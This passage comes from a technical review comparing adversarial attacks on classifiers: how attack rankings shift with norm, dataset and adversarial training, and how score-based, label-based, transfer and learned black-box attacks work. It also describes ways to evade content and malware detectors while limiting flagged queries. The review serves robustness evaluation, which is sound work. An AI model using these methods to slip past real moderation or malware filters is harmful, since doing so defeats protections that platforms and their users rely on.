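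Across the study, rankings changed most under ℓ2, especially on MalMem, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that the type of data largely determines whether a ranking stays the same after adversarial training, and that image rankings carry over poorly under every threat model. Image rankings do seem to be affected more often, but the ℓ2 rankings on MalMem, which isn't an image dataset, were among the most disrupted.

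Counting computing time made the attack rankings for ordinary and robust models more alike under ℓ2 on nearly every dataset. This makes sense if the two models have the same architecture, because a step of a given attack should then take about as long on either. But under ℓ0, counting time made the rankings less alike, particularly for images, so the time per step can't be the only factor. Some attacks may need more steps than others against robust models.

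*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attackers who have no direct access to the model, offers some evidence about why adversarial training could change how attacks rank. It measured the angle between the cross-entropy gradients of pairs of models on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust models were more similar to each other than to those of ordinary models, even when the robust models had very different architectures and sizes. Attacks follow these gradients, so if an attack exploits some feature of ordinary models' gradients, that feature may be absent from a robust model's gradients. The comparison doesn't show which attacks would rise or fall in the ranking.

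The robust models of Sheatsley and colleagues are also fairly weak representatives of adversarial training. All were trained on PGD examples with a step size of 0.01. The settings list 30 "epochs" of the attack for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10, presumably meaning steps. Three steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by 0.03 from its random start, and such a short search may miss many adversarial examples that a longer one would find. With only one training method and one attack norm, the experiment shows that adversarial training *can* overturn a ranking, but not how large the effect would be for a different training method or a modern robust model.

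### Larger studies of image models

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports results from AttackBench, the benchmark of 102 attack implementations, for nine networks across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It finds that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently do better than other attacks on both datasets. This is compatible with the 2022 finding that CIFAR-10 rankings don't carry over at all, because the studies compare different things. Sheatsley and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with digits, clothing and tables of measurements, not with other colour photographs. Their correlations also cover every attack, including hundreds of poor ones, whereas the AttackBench result concerns only the best attacks. CIFAR-10 rankings could therefore carry over to ImageNet without predicting which attacks work best against an intrusion detector.

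Some attacks changed rank even between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Evaluating the Evaluators* notes that VFGA, a very fast attack that stops early, succeeds less often and finds larger perturbations on more complex models. An attack's performance also varied significantly between libraries, so a ranking from one library's code may not hold for another's.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested whether a set of attacks chosen on some models works on others, which is closer to what a defender needs to know. They used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. On 17 of them, they ran a pool of seven attacks that look for the smallest successful change to an input, with extra runs from random starts and others aimed at particular wrong classes. They then built a mix of attacks in steps, each time giving more queries (forward or backward passes through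 the model) to whichever attack improved the average optimality score most per added query, until the total number of queries reached a limit. For each input, the mix keeps the smallest successful change that any of its attacks finds.

With a limit of 4,000 queries per input, the best mix depended strongly on the norm:

| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 3,200 | – | – | – |
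| FMN | 200 | 300 | 0 | 800 |
| PDPGD | 600 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| PDGD | – | – | 1,400 | – |
| ALMA | – | 0 | 1,000 | – |
| DDN | – | – | 0 | – |
| APGD, cross-entropy | – | 1,900 | 500 | 800 |
| APGD, difference of logits ratio | – | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,400 |

A dash means that the attack was not available for that norm. PDGD is closely related to PDPGD, and ALMA balances the size of the change against misclassification, using a weight that it adjusts as it runs. Scionis and colleagues adapted the versions of APGD used here to search directly for the smallest change. APGD appears under three norms, but no attack has a large share under all four. This result, from much stronger models than those in the 2022 study, supports the conclusion that the norm affects which attacks are worth running.

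DDN gets no queries, although it was the leading ℓ2 attack on both datasets in AttackBench. It may still have done well on the newer models, because even the best single attack adds nothing to a mix if the other attacks already find equally small changes for the same inputs.

The mixes worked about as well on the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had set aside as on the original 17. The average optimality score differed by less than 0.4 percentage points under every norm and at every query limit. For ℓ2, the average on the unseen models was 98.8 per cent with 4,000 queries and 99.6 per cent with 12,000. A defender with a new robust image model can therefore start from a mix chosen on other robust models and expect it to come close to the best result possible with the whole pool.

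However, a mix of attacks can stay effective on a new model even when the ranking of its members changes. If one attack weakens and another improves, the mix still uses the better of the two for each input, so its score may hardly change. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using several attacks than for any ranking being stable.

Scionis and colleagues also chose the mixes on one group of models and tested them on a similar group. Both groups contain CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, all 30 models are robust, and 22 were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The study does not test the change from an ordinary model to a robust one, which caused the most trouble in 2022.

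Results on two of the models suggest that the defence still matters. These were the only two trained against ℓ0 attacks, and with 4,000 queries the ℓ0 mix scored 91.1 and 92.5 per cent on them, compared with 95.8 to 99.4 per cent on the other 28. An unfamiliar defence does not fully explain the lower scores, because one of the two models was among the 17 used to choose the mix. The mix was a compromise across those 17, most of which were trained differently. With 12,000 queries, the scores on both models rose to about 98 per cent, so a larger budget made up for most of the mismatch.

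## Which attack components help, and under what conditions

An attack's rank can change completely with the norm, the dataset or the defence, but some of its components might still help almost everywhere. To check, Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 claims that one option beats another under a given condition, such as that cross-entropy beats Carlini-Wagner loss when the dataset is Phishing. Both options always belong to the same component, since comparing a loss with a random start makes no sense. The condition fixes the dataset, the threat model or one other component of the attack.

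The total includes one claim for each pair of options under each condition. The conditions include seven datasets and 63 threat models (three norms, each with 21 weights on computing time). For the optimiser, the 14 options of the other five components are also conditions, which makes 84. Four optimisers form six pairs, so there are 504 claims about optimisers alone.

### How the tests work

The test of whether Adam beats SGD on MNIST pairs each attack that uses Adam with the otherwise identical attack that uses SGD, then compares their area scores. A smaller area means a stronger attack. The **effect size** is the share of pairs in which the first option (here, Adam) has the smaller area.

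The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks them by size, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the pairs each option won. Suppose the first option wins four pairs by 5, 4, 3 and 2 points and loses a fifth by 1 point. The rank totals are 14 and 1. If the options were equally good, either would be equally likely to win each pair, and 2 of the 32 possible outcomes would give the first option a total of at least 14. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06. The effect size, which is the share of pairs the first option won, is 80 per cent.

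With 1,690 tests and a significance threshold of 0.01, about 17 claims would pass by chance if no option were better than any other. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore divided 0.01 by 1,690, which gives 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ (they print 5 × 10⁻⁶). At this stricter threshold, 1,536 claims (91 per cent) still passed.

The p-values overstate the evidence, because the test assumes that the matched pairs of attacks are independent and many of them are not. A claim about two optimisers on one dataset can draw on 144 pairs under each of 63 threat models, or more than 9,000 comparisons. Many of these comparisons are nearly identical, because changing the weight on time from 1.0 to 1.1 only rescores the same attacks. Many of the p-values are extremely small, including 344 that were too small for a 64-bit number to hold, but a stricter threshold doesn't correct for the dependence between pairs.

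The effect sizes are more informative. In attacks without a change of variables, cross-entropy's advantage over Carlini-Wagner loss passed the threshold, although cross-entropy did better in only 61 per cent of the pairs. Half of all claims had effect sizes above 80 per cent.

### The options that usually won

These are the results for ordinary models. The number of claims tested for each component follows from the number of its options and conditions.

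| Component | Claims tested | Claims that passed | Winners among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 504 | 503 | Adam 50%, SGD 33%, Momentum Best Start 16% |
| Loss | 504 | 472 | Identity 224, cross-entropy 161, Carlini-Wagner 87 |
| Norm layer | 255 | 205 | ℓ∞ 163, ℓ0 34, ℓ2 8 |
| Saliency map | 255 | 187 | No map 131, the other two 56 |
| Random start | 86 | 83 | With 51, without 32 |
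| Change of variables | 86 | 86 | Without 86 |

Adam's 50 per cent is the most that any optimiser could get, because each appears in only three of the six pairs. Adam must therefore have won nearly every comparison it was in. By the same reasoning, SGD nearly always beat Momentum Best Start, and Backward SGD lost to the other three.

Despite Adam's success, Cinà and colleagues found that the leading attacks in AttackBench use Adam or momentum only occasionally. Nearly all of them normalise the gradient, so its size doesn't affect the length of a step, and none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Adam's steps shrink when the gradient keeps changing direction, so it may have given the 2022 attacks some of the benefit that newer ones get from a step-size schedule. That can't fully explain Adam's success, because Momentum Best Start also shortens its steps and did worse than SGD.

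Identity loss, which Sheatsley and colleagues describe as using no loss function, won more often than any other loss. An attack that uses it still follows either the correct class's score or a saliency map's comparison of the classes. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) won none of the 472 claims. Its substitute for two-class data, which as printed provides no gradient, would lower its results in claims that pool all the datasets. But DLR also won no claim specific to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, so the substitute can't fully explain DLR's results.

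Random starts did better in 51 of 83 claims. Many of the claims where they did worse probably come from the 21 of 86 conditions that use an ℓ0 budget. That budget counts the features changed, so a random start that shifts every feature uses a lot of it.

More strangely, Sheatsley and colleagues report that ℓ∞ steps beat ℓ2 steps in 21 of 42 claims even when the budget was measured in ℓ2. Only 21 claims compare these two layers under an ℓ2 budget, one for each weight on time, so the 42 must include another pair of layers. The ℓ∞ layer won all but seven of the 170 claims it appears in, so it must have beaten the ℓ2 layer in at least 14 of the 21, and may well have won them all.

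Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that attacks don't always need to follow the size of each gradient entry. Speed could also help the ℓ∞ attack. With the same step size α, an ℓ2 step on an MNIST image has length α, while a sign step that moves all 784 pixels has length 28α. The ℓ∞ attack can then reach the boundary in far fewer steps. All but one of the 21 weights penalize time, as do 60 of the 63 threat models, so the tallies reflect attackers with limited time more than attackers who care only about distortion.

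### Parts that help only in certain combinations

Each claim describes an average over many attacks, most of which nobody would choose to run, and the best attacks can differ considerably from that average. For example, of the three attacks that ranked first on MNIST by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1 per cent, two use DLR and none uses a random start.

Sheatsley and colleagues list that budget for every attack, which makes it possible to see how two components work together. The attacks below all have an ℓ2 layer and no saliency map, random start or change of variables:

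| Loss | SGD | Adam | Momentum Best Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Cross-entropy | Failed | 0.21 | Failed |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 0.17 | 0.22 | **0.12** |

DLR is the best loss with Momentum Best Start and the worst with Adam. Adam is the only one of these optimisers that works with cross-entropy, but it is no better than plain SGD with any other loss. An attacker who combined the optimiser and loss that usually do best, Adam and identity loss, would need a budget of 0.19, more than 1.5 times that of the best attack in the table. The 1 per cent rule is cruder than the area score, so these numbers don't refute the tests, but they show that a component's average performance is a poor guide to how well a particular combination works.

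The change of variables came out worse in all 86 claims, but it does help some attacks. Attacks that combine an ℓ2 layer, the DeepFool map and plain SGD steps, with no random start, fail the 1 per cent test with all four losses. Adding the change of variables makes all four pass, at budgets between 0.20 and 0.27.

For MNIST with ℓ0 budgets, Sheatsley and colleagues advise that attacks using the Jacobian saliency map are likely to beat those using the DeepFool map. Yet when they compared only attacks with an ℓ0 layer, the DeepFool map, or no map at all, was almost always better than the Jacobian map. Both findings can be right, because the advice comes from tests that include attacks built for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The Jacobian map gives many features a score of zero, and the attack leaves those features unchanged whichever norm layer follows. This can greatly reduce the ℓ0 distance of an attack that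 would otherwise change every pixel. The map helps much less in an attack with an ℓ0 layer, which already changes only one pixel at a time.

### What adversarial training changed

Sheatsley and colleagues repeated the tests on the adversarially trained models. Only 334 of the 1,690 effect sizes, about a fifth, changed by 10 percentage points or more. Some of those changes were very large:

| Claim | Condition | Ordinary models | Robust models |
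|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy beats DLR | CIFAR-10 | 51% | 96% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss beats DLR | CIFAR-10 | 49% | 81% |
| No map beats the DeepFool map | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy beats identity loss | MalMem | 26% | 69% |
| No random start beats a random start | MalMem | 55% | 90% |
| Cross-entropy beats Carlini-Wagner loss | No saliency map | 52% | 83% |
| Cross-entropy beats DLR | NSL-KDD | 86% | 55% |

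The paper gives the effect size for robust models and how much it differs from the effect size for ordinary models, but not the direction of the change. In the first six rows the effect size must have risen, because a fall would mean it started above 100 per cent. In the last row it must have fallen, because a rise would put the effect size for ordinary models at 24 per cent, a clear win for DLR, and DLR had no wins on ordinary models.

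Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy does well because the robust models were trained with the same loss, both to fit the labels and to generate the PGD examples. If so, an attack would be especially effective when its loss matches the one used in the defence's training. In the sixth row, cross-entropy improved greatly relative to Carlini-Wagner loss, which fits this idea.

Other rows fit this explanation badly. The training did not use Carlini-Wagner loss, yet that loss also came to outperform DLR by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, so part of the change there must come from DLR getting worse. On NSL-KDD, where the defence also used cross-entropy, the advantage of cross-entropy over DLR shrank. It is also unclear why training a model to withstand cross-entropy attacks should leave it most exposed to them, when one could just as easily expect the opposite.

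### Cross-entropy on other robust models

Tests on larger sets of robust models mostly favour **margin losses** such as Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR, which measure the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced DLR in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and ran PGD with cross-entropy and both margin losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The best version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84 per cent with cross-entropy, 50.42 with Carlini-Wagner loss and 50.47 with DLR, so using cross-entropy alone would have overestimated robustness by more than 4 points. The two margin losses were about equal on average, but DLR was more dependable. On individual models, Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 per cent worse than DLR and never more than 5 per cent better.

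The ImageNet results in AttackBench support the same conclusion. The version of APGD that uses the DLR loss by default performed far better than the cross-entropy version, though the two also differ in their code.

These studies don't directly contradict the 96 per cent figure. Sheatsley and colleagues used one robust CIFAR-10 model, trained with a very short PGD attack, and they averaged over combinations that pair DLR with saliency maps it wasn't designed for. But their result is a poor reason to prefer cross-entropy when testing a modern robust model.

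Cross-entropy can also make an attack fail for a reason unrelated to the defence. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example, shown here with ten classes. Suppose an attack can reach either of two inputs. For the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. For the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. The model misclassifies only the second input. The cross-entropy loss is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attack that maximises this loss will choose the first and miss the adversarial example. An attack that maximises a margin loss will choose the second.

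Average cross-entropy can be a poor guide to robustness for a similar reason, since it measures the probability of the correct class and not whether another class has a higher one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two adversarially trained models had mean losses only 0.052 apart after a 20-step PGD attack, but their robust accuracies differed by nearly 60 percentage points. However, the losses were measured at an attack budget of 0.1 and the accuracies at 0.2, so the models may have been similar at the smaller budget and very different at the larger one.

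Some of cross-entropy's failures come from rounding error, and an attacker can fix them without switching to a margin loss. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse how rounding distorts the gradient when a model is very confident. They build on an existing remedy, which divides all the scores by the gap between the top two before computing the loss and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient.

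This fixes the failure in the three-feature linear model whose scores were multiplied by 100. Dividing the scores of 200, 150 and 130 by the gap of 50 gives 4, 3 and 2.6. The correct class's probability falls from 1 (after rounding) to 0.62, and the signs of the gradient become (−, +, +), which point towards the nearest boundary. Yu and colleagues replace the division with a scaling factor chosen to minimise the worst-case rounding error. They report that the resulting loss beats plain cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

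This suggests another explanation for cross-entropy's improvement on the robust models of 2022. Adversarial training often makes a model less confident, which would reduce the rounding problem. That could explain why cross-entropy improved relative to Carlini-Wagner loss, but not why Carlini-Wagner loss improved relative to DLR, since this rounding affects neither Carlini-Wagner loss nor DLR.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a version of PGD that switches between cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR during a single attack. Robust accuracy under this attack was on average 0.418 per cent lower than under the strongest white-box attack in AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack's versions of PGD have a better optimiser. It also beat GAMA-PGD, another modified form of PGD, on 11 of 15 robust models and tied on two. The gains are small,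 but they suggest that a loss that is weaker on its own can help an attack make progress where another loss stalls.

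## Attackers who cannot see inside the model

All 576 attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues study follow the model's gradients, which an attacker who can't see inside the model can't compute. Such an attacker may be able to query the model and get back a score for every class, scores for the top few classes, or only the final label. Some can't send test queries at all. In every case the attacker still wants a direction that shrinks the correct class's lead, but the method for finding one depends on the feedback, and poorer feedback usually means more queries.

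### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure a derivative by trial, changing one feature slightly and noting how the scores respond. Let L be any loss that the attacker can compute from the scores, h a small number, and eᵢ the change that raises feature i by 1 and leaves the others alone. The finite-difference estimate is

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

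In the three-feature linear model used earlier, class 1 leads class 2 by 0.5. With h at 0.01, raising feature 1 by h increases the lead to 0.53, and lowering the feature by h reduces the lead to 0.47. The estimate is therefore 0.06/0.02, or 3, which is the exact value.

Estimating a gradient takes two queries per feature. That is six queries for the small model, but 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features. An attack of 100 steps would use 614,400 queries on one image. Measuring each change from x, instead of between points on both sides of it, reduces the number to 3,073 queries per step but makes the estimate less accurate.

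Each query returns the scores of all ten classes, so the same 6,144 queries are enough to estimate the whole Jacobian, including the separate rows that JSMA and DeepFool need. DeepFool can also work from probabilities, because it needs only the differences between class scores, and taking logarithms of the probabilities recovers those differences.

To save queries, attackers change many features at once. They pick n random directions rᵢ, measure how fast the loss changes along each, and average the directions with those rates as weights:

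(1/n) · Σᵢ [ ( L(x + h·rᵢ) − L(x) ) / h ] · rᵢ

Suppose the first two directions in the linear model are (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). The lead grows at a rate of 3 along both, so the estimate is (3, 0, 0), while the true gradient is (3, −1, −1). With three queries, the attacker has found the most important feature but missed the other two. Trying more directions would improve the estimate, and the attacker can decide how much accuracy is worth the extra queries.

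Other attacks don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack changes the colour of a random square in the image, keeps the change if it brings the model's scores closer to a misclassification, and then tries another square. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran it on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It fooled the network on every image, with a median of 67 queries. With that many queries, an attacker using finite differences would have finished measuring only 33 of the 3,072 features.

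Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found in *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks on image classifiers, that random search tends to do better than gradient estimation under a fixed budget, especially in ℓ∞, but that gradient estimation does better when the goal is the smallest change.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the model returns only a label, most small changes produce no visible effect, and a finite difference tells the attacker nothing. At the decision boundary, however, a tiny change can flip the label. Label-based attacks therefore start from an input that the model already puts in another class and work back towards the original. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the pattern that most of them follow. In HopSkipJump, a well-known example, each round goes like this:

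1. Search the line between the original and the misclassified input for the boundary. Halving the interval each time locates it to within a thousandth of the distance in about ten queries.
2. Try n small random changes rᵢ from the boundary point. Set zᵢ to +1 if the model gives a wrong label and to −1 if it gives the correct one.
3. Average the changes as (1/n) · Σᵢ zᵢ · rᵢ, which gives a direction pointing away from the correct class.
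4. Step in that direction, then search again for a boundary point closer to the original.

The average in step 3 resembles the one used with scores, but each query now shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. The estimate is noisier, so the attack needs more queries. An older attack, OPT, instead measures the distance to the boundary along every random direction. This gives a more accurate estimate but requires a whole search for each direction.

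The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later attacks reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks on an ImageNet model, HopSkipJump took 1,752 queries to reach a median ℓ2 change of 10. Under ℓ∞, it took 3,591 queries to reach 8/255, while RayS took 328. RayS suits ℓ∞ because it changes every pixel by the same amount and searches by flipping the signs of those changes in one rectangle at a time.

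Those attacks were untargeted. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues report that the best label-based method succeeds 20 per cent of the time with a limit of 10,000 queries. Attacks that use all the scores almost always succeed within that limit.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker who cannot send test queries to the target can train or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the result to the target. This works to the extent that the two models have similar decision boundaries. The attacker can't check whether they do, and success on the substitute is a poor predictor of success on the target.

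Suya and colleagues compared 11 transfer attacks, all extensions of BIM that smooth the gradients or vary the inputs. The attacks fooled the substitutes almost immediately, but their success against the target kept rising long afterwards. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20 per cent at 40 steps, a step count taken from earlier work, to nearly 80 per cent with more steps. An attack that stops at the smallest successful change would have stopped at the substitute's decision boundary, so attacks that rank well for small distortion may transfer poorly.

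More attack steps don't always help. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked at around ten steps while the loss on the substitute kept rising. Suya and colleagues found no reliable signal on the substitute for when to stop.

They also argue that a fair comparison should give each attack the same amount of time, not the same number of steps. With equal steps, a rival attack called SMI-FGSM looked slightly stronger than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Like any timing comparison, this one depends on the hardware and code, but an attacker who can wait has no reason to stop at 40 steps.

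Easy tests can hide differences between transfer attacks. Nearly all the attacks fooled ordinary models when given a large budget, but the best and worst were about 30 percentage points apart against an adversarially trained model. One attack did well in most settings, but two others beat it on a different robust target.

### Who has studied which attacker

*Back in Black* (2021), an earlier survey, sorted 20 papers into score-based, label-based, transfer and "non-traditional" attacks. These categories leave out what the attacker brings along, such as data or ready-made models. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks and classified them on four axes:

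- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final input;
- whether a query returns only the label, the top few scores or all of them;
- how far the attacker's own data overlaps with the target's training data;
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

A ready-made model counts according to the data that someone else used to train it. The axes make 24 combinations, and in 2023 half of them were empty:

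| Attacker's own data | No queries | Label only | Top few scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, little or none | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| No overlap, plenty | – | – | – | – |
| Partial overlap, little | Studied | – | – | Studied |
| Partial overlap, plenty | – | – | – | – |
| Full overlap, little | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |
| Full overlap, plenty | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |

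Some of the gaps cover realistic situations. Commercial services often return the top few scores, and someone attacking a medical image classifier could easily collect millions of ordinary photographs but not the hospital's scans. An empty cell means that nobody had worked out how much the extra data or scores would help an attacker, who could still ignore them and use an attack that needs less.

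Suya and colleagues tried to fill one gap by adapting Square Attack to a model that returns only its top label and that label's score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the only existing attack for this setting but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. An attacker who also sees the score should never do worse than one who sees only the label, so the existing methods evidently did not use the score well.

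Comparing attackers with unequal access causes the opposite problem, because it makes a new attack look better than it is. ODS-RGF uses four substitute models to choose the directions in which it queries the target, and its inventors compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They first tried adversarial examples made on the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only on the images where those failed:

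| Attack | Uses substitutes | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | **117** |

The older attack alone needed almost twice as many queries as the new one, but combined with transferred examples it needed less than a tenth as many. Most of that saving must come from images whose transferred examples fooled the target immediately. If the remaining images still needed 2,317 queries each, an average of 117 would mean that about 95 per cent transferred. The combination would then save much less against a target less similar to the substitutes.

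An attacker without a good substitute could try to copy the target by querying it, but one such method needs at least 4 million queries for a CIFAR-10 model. That many queries could make sense only for someone who plans to attack the same model many times.

### Queries that raise an alarm

Query counts treat all queries alike, but a social network doesn't. A user can upload hundreds of holiday photographs without trouble, while a few pictures that the filter blocks may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the attacker's cost as

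Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the model labels as bad, c₀ is the base cost of any query, and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. In their ImageNet tests, they treated the label the attacker was trying to evade as "bad". The model flagged at least half of the queries from every attack they tried, and 84 per cent of those from the Boundary Attack.

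Much of this comes from the search for the boundary. About half the queries in a binary search land on the flagged side. An attacker can instead start on the harmless side and move towards the original in steps of a thousandth of the distance. This triggers only one flag but may take 1,000 queries instead of ten. As a compromise, she can take up to about 32 large steps until the first flag, go back one step, and continue in small ones. This triggers two flags and takes at most about 63 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one or two eggs.

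They built these searches into existing attacks. The numbers below are for ImageNet, and those for the stealthy versions follow from the ratios that Debenedetti and colleagues report:

| Goal | Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ change of 8/255 | RayS | 244 | 84 |
| | Stealthy RayS, two-stage search | 138 | 77 |
| | Stealthy RayS, full search | **103** | 287 |
| ℓ2 change of 10 | HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 |
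| | Stealthy OPT, full search | 686 | about 1,670,000 |
| | Stealthy HopSkipJump, full search | **611** | about 1,130,000 |

Under ℓ∞, the two-stage search makes fewer queries of both kinds, flagged and ordinary, partly because it also stops a search early once it has made enough progress. Under ℓ2, stealthy HopSkipJump avoids 342 flags but makes more than a million extra queries, so it is worthwhile only if a flag is at least about 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the attack may or may not be worthwhile.

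They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is visible, the original attack needed 172 flagged queries. The stealthy version needed 79, though it used somewhat more queries in total. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need 25 accounts for the original attack or 12 for the stealthy one. That is a real reduction, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

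*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) makes a different criticism, that stealthy attacks don't count harmless queries and so make millions of them. The formula of Debenedetti and colleagues does count these queries, but many of their experiments give them zero weight. The 2025 paper proposes label-based attacks that reduce the weighted total of flagged and harmless queries, rather than the number of flagged queries alone.

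Score-based attacks look worse by this measure than by a plain query count. They start from the original, bad input, so nearly every query before the attack succeeds gets flagged. A transfer attack risks no flags until the attacker submits the finished example, though that example is less likely to work.

### Fitting these attacks into the scheme

Sheatsley and colleagues suggested two black-box components for their scheme but did not test them. The first would replace the Jacobian with a Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which uses a smooth function in place of a part of the model that has no usable gradient. The second would use Papernot and colleagues' method of generating training data for a substitute model as a kind of saliency map.

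Query-based estimates fit the scheme more directly, but the attacker has fewer components to choose from when the model returns less information. With all the scores, an attacker can estimate the full Jacobian and use any of the four losses and three saliency maps. With only labels, the boundary search estimates just the direction of the gradient of the correct class's lead over the other classes, so the attacker can choose the norm layer and the traveler but not a loss or saliency map. All 576 attacks can run on a substitute model, but their white-box ranking may not predict which of them transfer to the target.

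Three of the researchers behind the scheme later worked on *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacker learns its own strategy through reinforcement learning. The attacker is a program, called the agent, that tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It receives the current image, the correct label and the model's scores, then picks five values in the image and changes each by up to 0.05. Its reward is the fall in the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and the attack keeps the change only if that probability falls. A second version also rewards the agent for keeping the total change small.

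Domico and colleagues trained agents against three networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. During training, the agents' success rate rose by up to 13.2 per cent and the number of queries per successful attack fell by up to 16.9 per cent. On unseen images, the agents produced up to 17 per cent more adversarial examples than standard black-box attacks, with 31 per cent fewer queries.

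The query counts leave out training, where every action also uses a query. If training took a million queries and saved 100 per image, for example, the attacker would have to attack 10,000 images to make up for the training queries. Domico and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could spread the training queries over time or train on a substitute model. Training on a substitute would save queries, but the agent would also have to transfer from the substitute to the target model.

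Krone and colleagues avoid this cost by training a new agent for each image and stopping as soon as it succeeds. Their attack, RIBA, learns a probability distribution over changes to the image, along with a tiny network that predicts how well a change will work. After each query it updates the network 40 times and the distribution 120 times, so it replaces queries with computation on the attacker's own machine. On the 9,498 CIFAR-10 images that the target classified correctly, with the same ℓ∞ budget for every attack, the results were:

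| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | **107** | **50** |

SimBA is another random search, which adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time. The comparison slightly favours RIBA, because Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings against this kind of network on CIFAR-10 but ran the other attacks with the settings suggested for them. With almost the same settings on ImageNet, RIBA's median number of queries was still 22.5 per cent lower against a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

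*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports an average of 60 queries, fewer than RIBA's 107, but the two figures are hard to compare because its attack trains an agent beforehand, targets a different CIFAR-10 network and makes changes with an average ℓ2 size of 1.3. The size of the changes isn't reported for most of the other attacks in the paper's table, so its lead over them may partly come from allowing larger changes.

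Learned attackers may be more useful where the inputs aren't images and changing them in small numerical steps makes little sense. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used one against detectors of malicious Windows programs. The attacker needed only a verdict of malicious or benign on each file it submitted, with no knowledge of the detector's features or structure.

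## Attackers whose inputs must stay valid or look natural

A small norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to be realistic, though researchers often treat it as a sign of realism. A small change can produce an input that could never occur, and a large change can leave the input's meaning intact.

A network-flow record summarises one connection in fields such as its protocol, its service and the number of packets sent. SSH, a service for logging in to remote machines, runs over the protocol TCP, while NTP, which sets clocks, runs over UDP. An attack that switches an SSH record from TCP to UDP changes only one field, but no real connection would produce the resulting record. Other fields depend on each other arithmetically. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that packet counts constrain the number of bytes per packet, and treats records that break this relation as ones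 no real flow could generate.

Attacks that ignore such rules can produce invalid inputs. Tables usually store a category as one number per possible value, with a 1 for the value that applies and a 0 for each of the others. When *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran the label-based attack HopSkipJump without constraints, each of these numbers averaged over 700 for one category.

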